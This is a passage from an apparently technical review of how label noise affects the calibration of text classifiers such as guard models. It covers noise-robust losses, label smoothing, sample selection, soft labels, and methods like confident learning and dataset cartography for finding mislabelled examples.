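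The experiments that support these corrections mostly leave this case untested, because Penso and Liu, Lyu and colleagues corrupted labels artificially, without regard to the classifier's mistakes. How often guard models share errors with their test labels has to be measured, and the rate probably differs between a test set split off from the training data and one that other people labelled under the same policy. Checking only the texts on which classifier and label disagree will not reveal this rate. In the example, an auditor who re-reads those 50 texts finds no wrong labels, because all 100 are among the 950 texts on which classifier and label agree.

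## Experiments with corrupted labels and noise-robust training

A classifier that perfectly fits labels with random errors gives probabilities that are too close to even odds. To check whether real training has this effect, researchers replace a known share of the training labels with wrong ones and test on unaltered labels. They have found that classifiers are underconfident after short training and tend to be overconfident after long training. Most methods for training on noisy labels aim to improve accuracy, and several make the probabilities less well calibrated.

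### A text classifier trained on flipped labels

In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri of Intel fine-tuned Laya, a language encoder with about 395 million parameters. Laya reads a message and a multiple-choice question, such as which department should handle a support ticket, and gives each answer a probability. A language model wrote the 2,818 training messages and 1,065 test messages. Khan and Misri kept a message only if the same model later chose the intended answer without being shown it.

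They then replaced 10%, 20% or 40% of the training answers with other answers drawn at random, fine-tuned Laya for four passes over the data and scored it on uncorrupted test answers. Another run used confusable-pair noise, which replaced 20% of the answers with the wrong answer that models trained on clean data ranked highest. The table gives the gap in percentage points and all other figures as percentages. Mean confidence is accuracy plus the signed gap.

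| Corrupted training labels | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Signed gap | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (average of four runs) | 86.9 | 93.5 | +6.6 | 7.0 |
| 10%, random | 86.7 | 82.1 | −4.6 | 6.4 |
| 20%, random | 83.5 | 71.2 | −12.3 | 13.1 |
| 40%, random | 78.1 | 53.8 | −24.3 | 24.4 |
| 20%, confusable pair | 79.4 | 72.2 | −7.2 | 8.9 |

Corrupting a tenth of the labels took the model from 6.6 points overconfident to 4.6 points underconfident. ECE improved slightly, but it takes absolute values and so doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. If the gap between confidence and accuracy changes linearly with noise, it crosses zero at about 6% wrong labels. A developer who tested the model at that noise level might see a low ECE and conclude that the labels were good, when the wrong labels had offset the model's overconfidence.

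Confidence fell by close to the amount the theory predicts. With three possible answers and a share ε of random errors, a model that fits the noisy labels perfectly turns a probability p into (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)/2. A calibrated clean model with Laya's accuracy would have a mean confidence of 0.87, and this formula lowers it to 0.79, 0.71 and 0.55 at the three noise levels. The measured values are 0.82, 0.71 and 0.54. Some of Laya's questions have more than three answers, but that changes the prediction by about two points. The noisy models therefore behaved much as if they were calibrated to the corrupted labels.

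Confusable-pair noise gave a lower ECE than random noise at the same rate, but a less accurate classifier. Mean confidence was about the same in both runs, and ECE was lower only because the model made more mistakes, which brought its accuracy closer to its confidence. When every mislabeled example of a class gets the same wrong label, the model can learn the confusion as a rule. This is always the case with two classes, which is what guard models usually learn from.

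### Corrupted calibration labels

Khan and Misri note that wrong labels could have lowered confidence in these results through both the training loss and the temperature. Laya's training program holds back a tenth of the rows to fit temperatures, and in the noisy runs those rows came from the corrupted file. No run separates the two effects, but fine-tuning on corrupted labels and fitting the temperatures on clean ones would.

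Random errors in calibration labels can make a filter for AI outputs much too cautious. *IntroConformal* (2026) tests a filter that removes doubtful claims from image descriptions written by a vision-language model. The filter uses labelled claims to choose a threshold that keeps a measure of factual error below 10%. When the researchers flipped 15% of the calibration labels at random, the threshold rose only from 0.940 to 0.964, but the abstention rate rose from 25% to 77% and the measured error fell from 5.4% to below 0.1%. This happened because random flips make the claims look less reliable than they are. The researchers warn that systematic labelling errors could instead make the threshold too lax.

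Khan and Misri ran each noise level only once, and their labels all come from language models. ECE shifted by 11 points between clean labels and 10% noise, much more than it varied among the clean runs, where it ranged from 6.6% to 7.3%. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly certain for this model and training program, though its cause is uncertain.

### Memorisation and overconfidence

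Large networks can also memorise individual training labels, including wrong ones. If a text appears once in the training data with the label "unsafe", the log loss on that text is lowest when the classifier gives it a score of 1, no matter how likely the label is to be wrong.

*Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (Feng, Zhi and colleagues, 2026) analyses the extreme case in which every input has one noisy label and the network fits all of them. Confidence is then 1 on every input, so ECE equals one minus accuracy. A classifier with 80% accuracy would be overconfident by 20 percentage points. This case is idealised, since a real guard model mostly scores texts that were not in its training data.

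Collecting several labels for each text limits the harm from memorising noisy labels. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) defines memorisation as reproducing the proportion of each label that an item received. Under this definition, a network that memorises two "unsafe" labels and one "safe" label for a text gives it an "unsafe" score of 2/3 rather than 1.

A network trained on noisy labels can be underconfident before it becomes overconfident. *ProSelfLC* (2022) tracked image classifiers as they trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, with random label errors. Their confidence stayed well below their accuracy until they began to fit the wrong labels. In one network, underconfidence peaked at about that point, after some 21,000 updates. By the end of training, the networks were overconfident on mislabelled training images and underconfident on correctly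 labelled ones, but only slightly miscalibrated on test images. Long training on noisy labels therefore doesn't always leave a large calibration error on new data, perhaps because opposite errors can offset each other.

Khan and Misri tested longer training only with clean labels. Training Laya for 54 passes instead of four on 143 messages raised ECE from 6.7% to 20.6%, and training it for 20 passes on 564 messages raised ECE from 5.3% to 13.1%. Accuracy rose by 1.9 points in each case, which could be chance. They do not say whether the longer-trained models were over- or underconfident, but they were probably overconfident, since the clean models trained for four passes already were. They also did not measure whether Laya memorised the corrupted labels in the noisy runs, though it probably memorised few of them in four passes.

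Whether a classifier trained on noisy labels ends up overconfident or underconfident seems to depend on the length of training, the number of labels per text and the final calibration step. A pre-trained model that makes a few passes over the data tends to end up underconfident, while a large network that makes many passes over data with one label per text tends to become overconfident. Temperature scaling is applied last and can override either effect. If the held-out labels are clean, it removes most of the average gap between confidence and accuracy. If they contain random errors, it lowers confidence to match the accuracy measured on those labels, so even a network that had memorised its training data would end up underconfident.

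### No comparable experiment on guard models

A brief search found no experiment that adds label noise to a guard model's training data and reports the model's calibration. The nearest studies vary how a case is presented but keep its label fixed. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) trains guard models to give consistent scores to paraphrases and also reports better calibration. *UniGuard* (2026) presents each of 1,000 safety cases in several formats and adds a calibration term to the training loss. All versions of a case share one label, so a labeling error in the source dataset would repeat in every version, and consistency between versions would not reveal it.

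Laya is a reasonable stand-in for a small guard model because it is also a fine-tuned language model that classifies text. But its test data had no rare unsafe class, and its label errors did not cluster in difficult topics. To test guard models, researchers would need to do short and long training runs, each with a clean and a corrupted calibration set, and report the signed gap as well as ECE.

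### How the training loss changes the score

Noise-robust methods change the loss, the labels or the choice of training examples. The table shows the unsafe score that minimises each of several losses for a text with a 70% chance of being unsafe. In the middle column, annotators mislabel 10% of each class, so the text has a 66% chance of receiving the label "unsafe". In the last column, the network has memorised a single "unsafe" label.

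| Training loss | Perfect fit, clean labels | Perfect fit, 10% noise | One label memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.70 | 0.66 | 1 |
| Log loss with backward or forward correction | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1 |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.95 |
| Generalised cross-entropy, exponent 0.7 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Mean absolute error | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only loss correction recovers the true probability from noisy labels, and only while the network doesn't memorise them.

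### Backward and forward correction

Both corrections need the label error rates. As before, a is the share of safe texts labelled unsafe and b the share of unsafe texts labelled safe. Backward correction rewrites the loss so that its average over the label errors equals the loss on the true label. If ℓ is the ordinary loss for a score s, the corrected loss for a text labelled unsafe is

$$\ell_{\text{back}}(s,\text{unsafe})=\frac{(1-a)\,\ell(s,\text{unsafe})-b\,\ell(s,\text{safe})}{1-a-b}.$$

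The formula for a text labelled safe swaps the two classes and the two error rates. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) extends this to any number of classes and proves that the correction is unbiased. With correct error rates and unlimited data, training with the corrected log loss leads to the true probability.

The minus sign causes problems in finite datasets. With a = 0.02 and b = 0.10, a text labelled unsafe has a corrected log loss of −0.51 at a score of 0.99 and −1.05 at 0.9999. Since the loss has no lower limit, a flexible network can keep reducing it by moving its scores closer to 0 or 1. For this reason, Feng and colleagues leave backward correction out of their main analysis. The 2016 paper suggests a compromise, which is to assume noise rates lower than the measured ones.

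The correction is safer when applied after training. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* uses it to fit either a temperature or the slope and intercept of Platt scaling, a similar recalibration method. One or two parameters fitted to thousands of texts cannot overfit to individual labels, and the paper also limits the range of the scores and parameters.

Forward correction changes the prediction before comparing it with the label. It treats s as the probability that the text is unsafe, converts it into the probability of an "unsafe" label and computes log loss from that:

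$$\ell_{\text{fwd}}(s,\text{unsafe})=-\ln\bigl(a+(1-a-b)\,s\bigr).$$

For a text labelled safe, the quantity inside the logarithm is one minus this probability. The loss is never negative, and at first it reduces the influence of implausible labels. If a text with a score of 0.01 is labelled "unsafe", ordinary log loss raises its logit with a gradient of 0.99. With the error rates above, forward correction allows for a 69% chance that the label is wrong, and the gradient falls to 0.30. Forward correction delays memorisation but doesn't prevent it, because training still raises the logit until the score reaches 1.

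Feng and colleagues tested forward correction on image classifiers, using the exact label error rates. Accuracy rose early in training, then fell back to the level reached without correction. Better estimates of the error rates would not have helped, since the exact rates were already used.

The results were much better when Feng and colleagues trained only a linear classifier on top of a pre-trained image encoder, which leaves little room to memorise. Forward correction then improved accuracy, mainly at high noise rates, and steadily reduced ECE. On CIFAR-10, a ten-category version of CIFAR-100, with 90% noise, forward correction with a frozen encoder and training on blended images reached 82.5% accuracy, compared with 42.9% for ordinary forward correction. But restricting the network in this way can also lower accuracy. On Clothing1M, a large set of clothing photographs with naturally occurring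 label errors, the same design reached 61.9%, compared with 69.0% for plain training.

### Losses designed to resist noise

Mean absolute error, which *Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy* (2026) writes as one minus the probability of the recorded label, needs no estimate of the noise. With two classes, the losses for "unsafe" and "safe" always add up to 1. If annotators flip each label with probability e, the expected loss is therefore

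$$(1-e)L+e(1-L)=e+(1-2e)L,$$

where L is the expected loss on clean labels. As long as e is below one half, the same scores minimise both, so random flips do not change the best classifier. Theorists call losses with a constant sum symmetric.

This loss is lowest when every text that is more likely unsafe than safe scores 1 and the rest score 0, so the best scores under it cannot be used as probabilities. An operator could not use them to rank texts for human review, because a text with a 55% chance of being unsafe gets the same score as one with a 99% chance. Olmin and Lindsten (2021), in *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels*, give a more general reason to expect a conflict between calibration and robustness to label noise. A strictly proper loss has its unique minimum at the true probability when labels are clean and at the probability of the noisy label when they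 are not, so a loss with the same minimum in both cases cannot be strictly proper. They also prove that symmetric losses do not guarantee calibration.

Mean absolute error is also hard to minimise, and generalised cross-entropy is a compromise between it and log loss. For a recorded label with probability p, the loss is

$$\ell_{\text{GCE}}=\frac{1-p^{\gamma}}{\gamma},\qquad 0<\gamma<1.$$

Papers usually call the exponent q, but q already stands for the true probability of "unsafe". As γ approaches 0 the loss becomes log loss, and at γ = 1 it is mean absolute error. *Top-k Classification and Cardinality-Aware Prediction* (2024) credits the loss to Zhang and Sabuncu and proves that minimising it leads to the best decisions. The probabilities are another matter. For a text with true probability q, the expected loss is lowest where

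$$\frac{s}{1-s}=\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/(1-\gamma)}.$$

With γ = 0.7, the exponent on the right is 3.33. A true probability of 70% means odds of 2.33 to 1, which become 16.8 to 1, so the classifier gives a score of 0.94. The decision to call the text unsafe is correct, but the score overstates the probability by 24 points.

Raising the odds to the power 3.33 is the same as temperature scaling with T = 0.3, so after a perfect fit, temperature scaling with T = 3.33 would undo the distortion. It would restore the probability of the noisy label rather than the true probability. In the table's example with 10% noise, 0.90 would become 0.66.

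Other methods push scores towards certainty more directly. In *ε-Softmax*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) add a number m to the largest predicted probability, then divide all probabilities by 1 + m. With m = 1, a top prediction of 0.60 becomes 0.80. They prove that this makes almost any loss more tolerant of noise, because losses become nearly symmetric when all predictions are close to 0 or 1. An operator who used the modified outputs as unsafe scores would have to recalibrate them.

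Robust losses do not reliably prevent memorisation. Olmin and Lindsten trained small networks on handwritten digits with up to 50% label noise. With log loss, the networks eventually fitted nearly all the wrong labels. With mean absolute error and random starting weights, they kept high test accuracy. But when training started from the weights of a network that had already memorised the labels, mean absolute error led to much the same overfitting as log loss. The training loss was also lower than from random weights, so the apparent resistance came from the optimiser getting stuck at a solution with a higher training loss.

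### Label smoothing

Label smoothing makes the labels less certain. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) defines the target as 1 − α + α/K for the recorded class and α/K for every other class, where K is the number of classes. With two classes and α = 0.1, the targets are 0.95 and 0.05.

A classifier that fits smoothed labels perfectly gives a score of (1 − α)s + α/2, where s is the probability of the label "unsafe". Label noise already moves scores towards 0.5, and smoothing moves them further. With a = 0.02, b = 0.10 and α = 0.1, smoothing lowers the score of a certainly unsafe text from 0.90 to 0.86. This makes an underconfident model more underconfident, but smoothing helps a network that memorises its training labels, because it caps the network's confidence at 0.95.

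In label relaxation, a variant of label smoothing, the loss is zero once the predicted probability of the recorded class is at least 1 − α. With α = 0.1, training stops pushing a score up at 0.90 and does not pull a score of 0.97 back down.

Two papers appear to disagree about how smoothing relates to loss correction. *To Smooth or Not?* (2021) proves that if both classes have the same error rate e, loss correction is equivalent to smoothing with a negative rate, 2e/(2e − 1). With e = 0.10 the rate is −0.25, and the labels 1 and 0 become 1.125 and −0.125. This moves the labels outwards to undo the noise, while ordinary smoothing moves them inwards. *An Investigation of how Label Smoothing Affects Generalization* (2020) equates the best smoothing rule with forward correction. The papers probably differ because they consider different outputs. Forward correction produces both an estimate of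 the true label and a softer prediction of the recorded label, which resembles the output of a smoothed model. A developer who wants the probability that a text is unsafe needs the estimate of the true label.

### Early stopping

Networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual label errors, so a developer can stop training before the memorising starts. Early stopping doesn't change the loss function, so even if it works perfectly, the score is the probability that an annotator would label the text unsafe, a + (1 − a − b)q.

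Olmin and Lindsten prove that when label error rates are equal for all classes, a classifier's decisions stay right but its probabilities are miscalibrated. They illustrate this on a simple two-dimensional dataset. With early stopping, a network trained with 20% of labels flipped had 98.4% accuracy on clean test data, compared with 99.2% after training on clean labels, but its probabilities were clearly less certain. A developer who checks only accuracy would miss this miscalibration.

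The stopping point also affects calibration. In the *ProSelfLC* experiments, underconfidence peaked when the network began to fit the noise, which is close to where a developer seeking the highest accuracy would stop. If the noise is class-conditional and the error rates a and b are known, the developer can convert each score s to (s − a)/(1 − a − b). After a perfect fit, this gives the same probabilities as forward correction.

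A related method replaces each label with a blend of the label and the model's prediction. *Learning with Noisy Ground Truth* (2024) defines the new target as βy + (1 − β)p, where y is the label, p is the prediction and β is the weight on the label. If training treats the blend as fixed at each step, the gradient is β times its usual size. The best fit does not change, so the method slows memorisation but does not correct the probabilities.

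### Dropping examples with a high loss

Small-loss selection keeps a training example only if its loss, −ln p, is below a cutoff, where p is the probability the model gives to the recorded label. The cutoff often comes from an estimate of the noise rate. For example, a developer who expects 10% of labels to be wrong drops the 10% of examples with the highest loss. In Co-teaching, a well-known version, two networks each select the examples that the other trains on.

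The method depends on timing. In *Learning with Noisy Ground Truth*, the training losses of an image classifier trained with 60% label noise separated into two groups early on, then merged again as the network memorised the wrong labels.

A high loss can also mean that a text is contested. Suppose a dataset has 900 clear texts and 100 contested ones, each with one annotator's label. The model gives the correct class of each clear text a probability of 0.98, and annotators have mislabelled 45 of these texts. For each contested text, 60% of annotators would say "unsafe", and the model correctly gives it a score of 0.60.

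| Texts | Number | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, correctly labelled | 855 | 0.02 |
| Clear, mislabelled | 45 | 3.91 |
| Contested, labelled unsafe | 60 | 0.51 |
| Contested, labelled safe | 40 | 0.92 |

If the developer counts every label that differs from the majority view as an error, the noise rate is 8.5%. Dropping the 85 examples with the highest loss removes all 45 mistakes, but also all 40 contested texts labelled safe. The remaining 60 contested texts are all labelled unsafe, so a model retrained on them moves towards a score of 1 for texts that four in ten annotators consider safe. In this example, a cutoff at a loss of 3 would remove only the mistakes. In real data, the losses of the two groups overlap, because models are sometimes confident about contested texts and unsure about clear-cut ones.

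*Noise Correction on Subjective Datasets* (2023) reports that, in subjective data, examples with higher losses tend to carry minority opinions. In *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model*, Anand, Mokhberian and colleagues (2024) found that models trained on a single combined label per text had low confidence on texts with high annotator disagreement. Earlier work had treated such texts as mislabelled.

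Selection can also remove a whole class. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) reports a test on skin images with 20% image-dependent label noise, in which Co-teaching discarded every correctly labelled example of two classes early in training and had zero accuracy on those classes. Selection could also discard unsafe texts if they were rare in a guard model's training data, because a model that has seen few of them still gives them low unsafe scores, and therefore high losses, when selection begins.

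Even successful selection can produce overconfident models. In tests by Feng and colleagues on CIFAR-10 with 50% noise, DivideMix, which separates examples by loss and treats the suspect ones as unlabelled, reached 94.6% accuracy, compared with 79.4% for plain training. At the same noise level, *Dirichlet-Based Prediction Calibration for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2024) found that DivideMix was often overconfident. Feng and colleagues also compared perfect selection, which kept exactly the correctly labelled examples, with forward correction using the true error rates. Selection was more accurate but had a markedly higher ECE.

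A separate model can choose the suspect examples instead, which avoids relying on a network that may already have memorised the errors. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, used several language models to check datasets that label whether a text is factually consistent with its source. Removing or flipping the training labels that the language models confidently contradicted improved the performance of fine-tuned models by up to 4%. But if the language models are confident about contested texts, removing the labels they contradict still makes the remaining labels too uniform.

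### Soft labels

A soft label keeps the disagreement as a number. If 60% of annotators call a text unsafe, the target t is 0.60, and the training loss is

$$-t\ln s-(1-t)\ln(1-s),$$

which is lowest at s = t. A network that memorises this target gives a score of 0.60, whereas one that memorises a majority vote gives 1.

de Vries and Thierens (2024), in *Learning with Confidence*, tested the value of soft labels in a simulation with two overlapping groups of points. They used either definite class labels or exact class probabilities to estimate the centre of a group. The probabilities gave better estimates at every sample size, and the advantage was largest when data were scarce or one class was rare. They then added random errors to the probabilities and left the definite labels clean. Soft labels still helped in small samples, but beyond about 50 points the definite labels gave better estimates.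 The comparison favours definite labels, which also contain errors in practice.

Soft-label methods predicted experts' definite labels as well as ordinary methods did on hospital data about urinary tract infections, and they estimated the experts' recorded confidence more accurately. This is encouraging for contested safety labels, although a doctor's stated confidence is not the same as the share of annotators who agree.

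Soft labels based on only a few annotators are coarse. If 70% of all annotators would call a text unsafe, three randomly chosen annotators agree unanimously 37% of the time, which makes the soft label 0 or 1. Collecting more labels per text reduces this problem but not the errors that annotators share. When Feng and colleagues increased the number of noisy labels per image from one to ten, the accuracy of forward correction rose steadily and approached that of perfect selection.

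## Using a model's confidence to find suspect labels

Most noise-robust training reduces the effect of wrong labels without correcting them. To correct them, a developer must first find them, and rereading a million texts would cost too much. A classifier can narrow the search. If it gives a text a probability near 1 of being unsafe but the recorded label is "safe", either the prediction or the label is probably wrong, and a person can reread the text.

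### How strongly a contradiction counts against a label

Suppose, as before, that annotators label 2% of safe texts unsafe (a = 0.02) and 10% of unsafe texts safe (b = 0.10), whatever the text. If a text with probability q of being unsafe has the label "safe", the odds that the label is wrong are

$$\frac{q}{1-q}\times\frac{b}{1-a}.$$

When the probability q that a text is unsafe is 0.50, a "safe" label has a 9% chance of being wrong. That chance rises to 48% at q = 0.90 and 91% at q = 0.99, and the label is more likely wrong than right only if q is above about 0.91. For an "unsafe" label to be more likely wrong than right, the probability that the text is safe must be above about 0.98. This threshold is higher because these annotators seldom mark a safe text unsafe.

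Nahum and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared language models' labels with the recorded labels in four factual-consistency datasets. The models disagreed with between 18% and 39% of the recorded labels, depending on the dataset. Experts reread these cases and found the recorded label wrong in a little under half. Among the disagreements where the models were more than 95% confident, the recorded label was wrong in over two-thirds.

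The formula only works if q comes from a model that wasn't trained on the suspect label. A network that has memorised the label "safe" gives the text a low unsafe score, so the score no longer conflicts with the label. The usual solution is cross-validation, in which the developer splits the dataset into, say, four parts, trains a model on three of them, scores the fourth, and repeats this until every text has a held-out score. Paraphrases and reformatted copies of a text belong in the same part, because a copy in the training data would probably carry the same wrong label.

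### Confident learning

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, turn this idea into a procedure that needs only the labels and the held-out probabilities, so it works with any classifier. Suppose a developer has 1,000 texts with these scores:

| Recorded label | Unsafe score | Number of texts |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.05 | 700 |
| Safe | 0.40 | 60 |
| Safe | 0.90 | 40 |
| Unsafe | 0.90 | 150 |
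| Unsafe | 0.60 | 30 |
| Unsafe | 0.05 | 20 |

The developer first computes a threshold for each class by averaging the model's probability for that class over the texts with that label. The threshold is 0.77 for "unsafe", averaged over the 200 texts labelled unsafe, and 0.88 for "safe", averaged over the 800 texts labelled safe.

A text counts towards a class if its probability for that class reaches that class's threshold. If it reaches both thresholds, it counts towards the class with the higher probability, and if it reaches neither, the method leaves it out. Forty texts labelled safe score 0.90, which is above the unsafe threshold of 0.77, so the method counts them as unsafe. Twenty texts labelled unsafe have a 0.95 probability of being safe, which is above the safe threshold of 0.88, so the method counts them as safe. The 90 texts that score 0.40 or 0.60 reach neither threshold.

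| | Inferred safe | Inferred unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled safe | 700 | 40 |
| Labelled unsafe | 20 | 150 |

To estimate the number of wrong labels in the whole dataset, the developer scales each row up to the number of texts with that label. The 40 becomes 43 and the 20 becomes 24, so about 67 labels, or 6.7%, are wrong. The scaled table also gives estimates of the two error rates, a = 3% and b = 20%. Corrections for label noise need these rates, but these estimates depend on the classifier being right.

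The last step is to rank the suspect labels and have people check them. A common method ranks them by the probability of the recorded label minus the highest probability of any other class. With two classes, this gives the same order as the probability of the recorded label alone. Reviewers would start with the 20 texts labelled unsafe that score 0.05, then check the 40 labelled safe that score 0.90.

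Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used model confidence to flag suspect labels in ten well-known test sets of images, text and audio. Five crowd workers reviewed each flagged item, except in the two largest datasets, where only a sample of the flagged items was reviewed. On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flags, ranging from 15% for handwritten digits to 90% for audio clips. A flag counted as confirmed if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with the recorded label, so the confirmed flags included items on which the workers had no majority view.

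Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, suspected that some of those workers had been careless, so they repeated the check on the same flagged reviews with stricter controls.

| Verdict on flagged reviews | Films, first check | Films, second check | Products, first check | Products, second check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority for one other label | 173 | 183 | 302 | 357 |
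| No majority | 552 | 358 | 430 | 153 |
| Recorded label correct | 585 | 769 | 268 | 490 |

In the second check, the share of confirmed flags fell from 55% to 41% for film reviews and from 73% to 51% for product reviews, so much of the apparent disagreement in the first check probably came from carelessness. Only 14% of the flagged film reviews in the second check had a majority for the opposite label, so flipping every flagged label automatically would have done more harm than good.

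### Training dynamics

Detectors based on training dynamics need only one model, rather than the several that cross-validation requires, because they use the model's predictions from before it memorises the labels. In *Dataset Cartography*, Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) track the probability that the model assigns to each example's recorded label after each pass over the data. They call the average of these probabilities "confidence", even though the recorded label may not be the class the model prefers, and the standard deviation "variability". Examples with low confidence and low variability are "hard to learn", and their labels are the most suspect. Examples with high variability are "ambiguous".

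Suppose an unsafe text has the wrong label "safe", and the model gives that label probabilities of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.30 after the first three passes. The average is 0.15 and the standard deviation 0.11, so the text is hard to learn. If the model then memorises the label and gives it 0.80 and 0.98 after two more passes, the average rises to 0.45 and the standard deviation to 0.38, so the text now looks ambiguous.

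Swayamdipta and colleagues tested the idea by flipping 1% of the labels in WinoGrande, a dataset in which a model chooses the right noun to fill a blank. After they retrained the model, the average probability alone separated flipped from unflipped examples perfectly. This was an easy test, because they had flipped only examples that the model found easy.

Real errors were harder to find. In SNLI, a set of about 500,000 sentence pairs labelled for whether one sentence implies or contradicts the other, the detector flagged some 15,000 pairs. Two of the researchers relabelled 50 flagged and 50 unflagged pairs without seeing the recorded labels. They judged 76% of the flagged pairs and 4% of the unflagged ones mislabelled or ambiguous. If these shares hold for the whole dataset, about 11,000 flagged pairs and 19,000 unflagged pairs are mislabelled or ambiguous, and the detector found little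 more than a third of the total. This estimate is very uncertain because the 4% is based on only about two pairs.

The area under the margin, proposed in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking* (2020), uses logits instead of probabilities. The margin is the logit of the recorded label minus the highest other logit, so it is negative when another class has a higher logit. The detector averages the margin over all passes. For the unsafe text above, the five margins are −2.9, −2.2, −0.8, 1.4 and 3.9, which average −0.14. A sixth pass with a probability of 0.999 would add a margin of 6.9 and raise the average to about 1.0, so this measure also depends on stopping training in time. To choose a cutoff, the method adds to the training data artificial examples that behave like mislabelled ones. It then treats any real example with a similar or lower average as mislabelled.

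Shevchenko and Bruches (2026), in *Data Filtering Methods for Training Language Models*, compared confident learning with dataset cartography on three Russian text datasets, using the same base model. Of 49,123 forum messages labelled by emotion, confident learning flagged 4% and cartography 9%. Of 2,337 sentence pairs labelled for whether one sentence follows from the other, confident learning flagged 35% and cartography 11%.

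Shevchenko and Bruches take the 35% as a sign of very noisy labels, but a weak model would explain it at least as well. The model's F1 score on this two-class task was only 0.64, and guessing would give about 0.5. (F1 combines the share of a class's items that the model finds with the share of its predictions for that class that are right.) Such a model would contradict about a third of the labels even if all of them were correct. Removing the flagged pairs raised F1 slightly, to 0.66, while removing the same number at random lowered it to 0.52. This shows that the flagged pairs were less useful for training than average, but not that a third of the labels were wrong.

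The third dataset contains sentences judged linguistically acceptable or unacceptable. It is closer to screening because one class is much rarer. Of the 1,567 sentences that confident learning flagged, 1,289 were in the rarer class, "unacceptable", and removing the flagged sentences lowered F1 from 0.66 to 0.63. Automatic removal thus carries the same risk for rare classes as small-loss selection.

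### The loss of a pre-trained language model

Chong and colleagues use a simpler detector. They fine-tune a pre-trained language model on the training labels, compute its loss on held-out texts and send the texts with the highest loss to reviewers first. With two classes, this again gives the same order as ranking by the probability of the recorded label, lowest first.

The detector still beat earlier ones by 9 to 36 percentage points in area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises what share of flags are right and what share of errors they catch across all cutoffs. Adding confident learning brought little or no improvement, so the gain seems to come from what the model learned in pre-training rather than from the rule for flagging.

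### What miscalibration does to the search

Uniform overconfidence barely affects confident learning. Suppose the model in the example of 1,000 texts squared the odds behind every score, so that 0.90 became 0.99 and 0.60 became 0.69. The thresholds would rise from 0.77 to 0.85 for "unsafe" and from 0.88 to 0.93 for "safe", but the table of counts and the ranking would stay the same.

The inflated score does harm when someone treats it as a true probability. With a = 0.02 and b = 0.10, a reviewer who sees an unsafe score of 0.99 on texts labelled safe would expect about nine in ten of those labels to be wrong. If the true probability is 0.90, fewer than half are. Inflated scores can also make a fixed cutoff flag too many labels, and a fixed cutoff can flag too few as well. A model that fits these noisy labels perfectly never scores above 0.90, so a cutoff of 0.95 would never flag a "safe"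 label.

Overconfidence in one class affects a plain comparison of verdict and label more than it affects confident learning. If the model triples the odds of "unsafe" for every text, the 60 texts labelled safe that scored 0.40 now score 0.67. The model now classifies them as unsafe, so a plain comparison flags 120 texts instead of 60. Confident learning still flags the same 60 texts as before because its thresholds change with the scores, rising to 0.86 for "unsafe" and falling to 0.78 for "safe". Northcutt and colleagues prove that, under class-conditional noise, the method still finds exactly the mislabelled examples if no error in a predicted probability moves it across a threshold. In the original example, a mislabelled unsafe text that should score 0.90 stays above the threshold if its score is no more than 0.13 too low.

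A threshold for a whole class cannot correct overconfidence about one topic, such as fiction or drugs. It can also be too low when unsafe texts are rare. In the earlier example with 1% unsafe texts, only 90 of the 288 "unsafe" labels were right, and a perfectly fitted classifier gives the other 198 texts a score of 0.02. The threshold for "unsafe" is then about 0.30. A text labelled safe with a score of 0.40 would therefore count as unsafe, even though the model gives it a 0.60 probability of being safe.

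### Errors that the model has learned

If annotators label 90% of harmless questions about drug doses as unsafe, the model learns the mistake and the search misses the wrong labels. Cross-validation doesn't help, because the same mistake occurs in every part of the data. The search instead ranks the correct "safe" labels on the other 10% as the most suspect, because they contradict the model's predictions. Flipping the flagged labels automatically would make the labels on all of these questions wrong.

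Chong and colleagues show that errors made by people are harder to detect than random ones. They took tweets in which experts had labelled each word's part of speech and replaced some of the labels, either at random or with labels that crowd workers had given. The random errors had distinctly high losses, while the losses of the human errors overlapped heavily with those of correct labels. As the share of the more systematic human errors grew, accuracy appeared to rise on test labels with the same kind of error but fell on the experts' labels.

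In their study of ten test sets, Northcutt and colleagues found that larger image classifiers matched the wrong labels more often than smaller ones did, and the correct labels less often. A model can learn the systematic errors in its training labels, so to find them a developer needs a model trained on other labels, or people who reread a random sample.

### Wrong, contested or merely hard

A low probability for the recorded label can mean that the label is wrong, that careful annotators would disagree, or that the text is clear to people but difficult for the model. Swayamdipta and colleagues compared their measures with the five human labels available for some of the SNLI pairs. Annotators tended to disagree on pairs where the model's average probability for the recorded label was low. Variability added little information beyond the average.

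To collect difficult images, benchmark builders often keep only those that current models get wrong, which also selects for mislabelled images. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) applied such "failure screens" to the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories that people have since relabelled twice. By the main relabelling, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. The share rises to 28% among images that one standard classifier gets wrong, and to 61% among the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers tested get wrong.

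Another 26% of those images have a correct label but show several labelled objects, so a classifier may have predicted a different one. Only 11% are correctly labelled images of a single object that no model can identify, which is what a benchmark builder wants. Ranking all images by the classifiers' average probability for the label and keeping the same number as the strictest screen gave almost the same share of wrong labels (58%).

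The strictest screen is precise but misses most errors. It flags 3.8% of the images, and 61% of those are mislabelled, which amounts to only about a fifth of all the wrong labels. It is also uncertain which labels are wrong, since for 14% of the images the two relabellings disagree on whether the original label is right.

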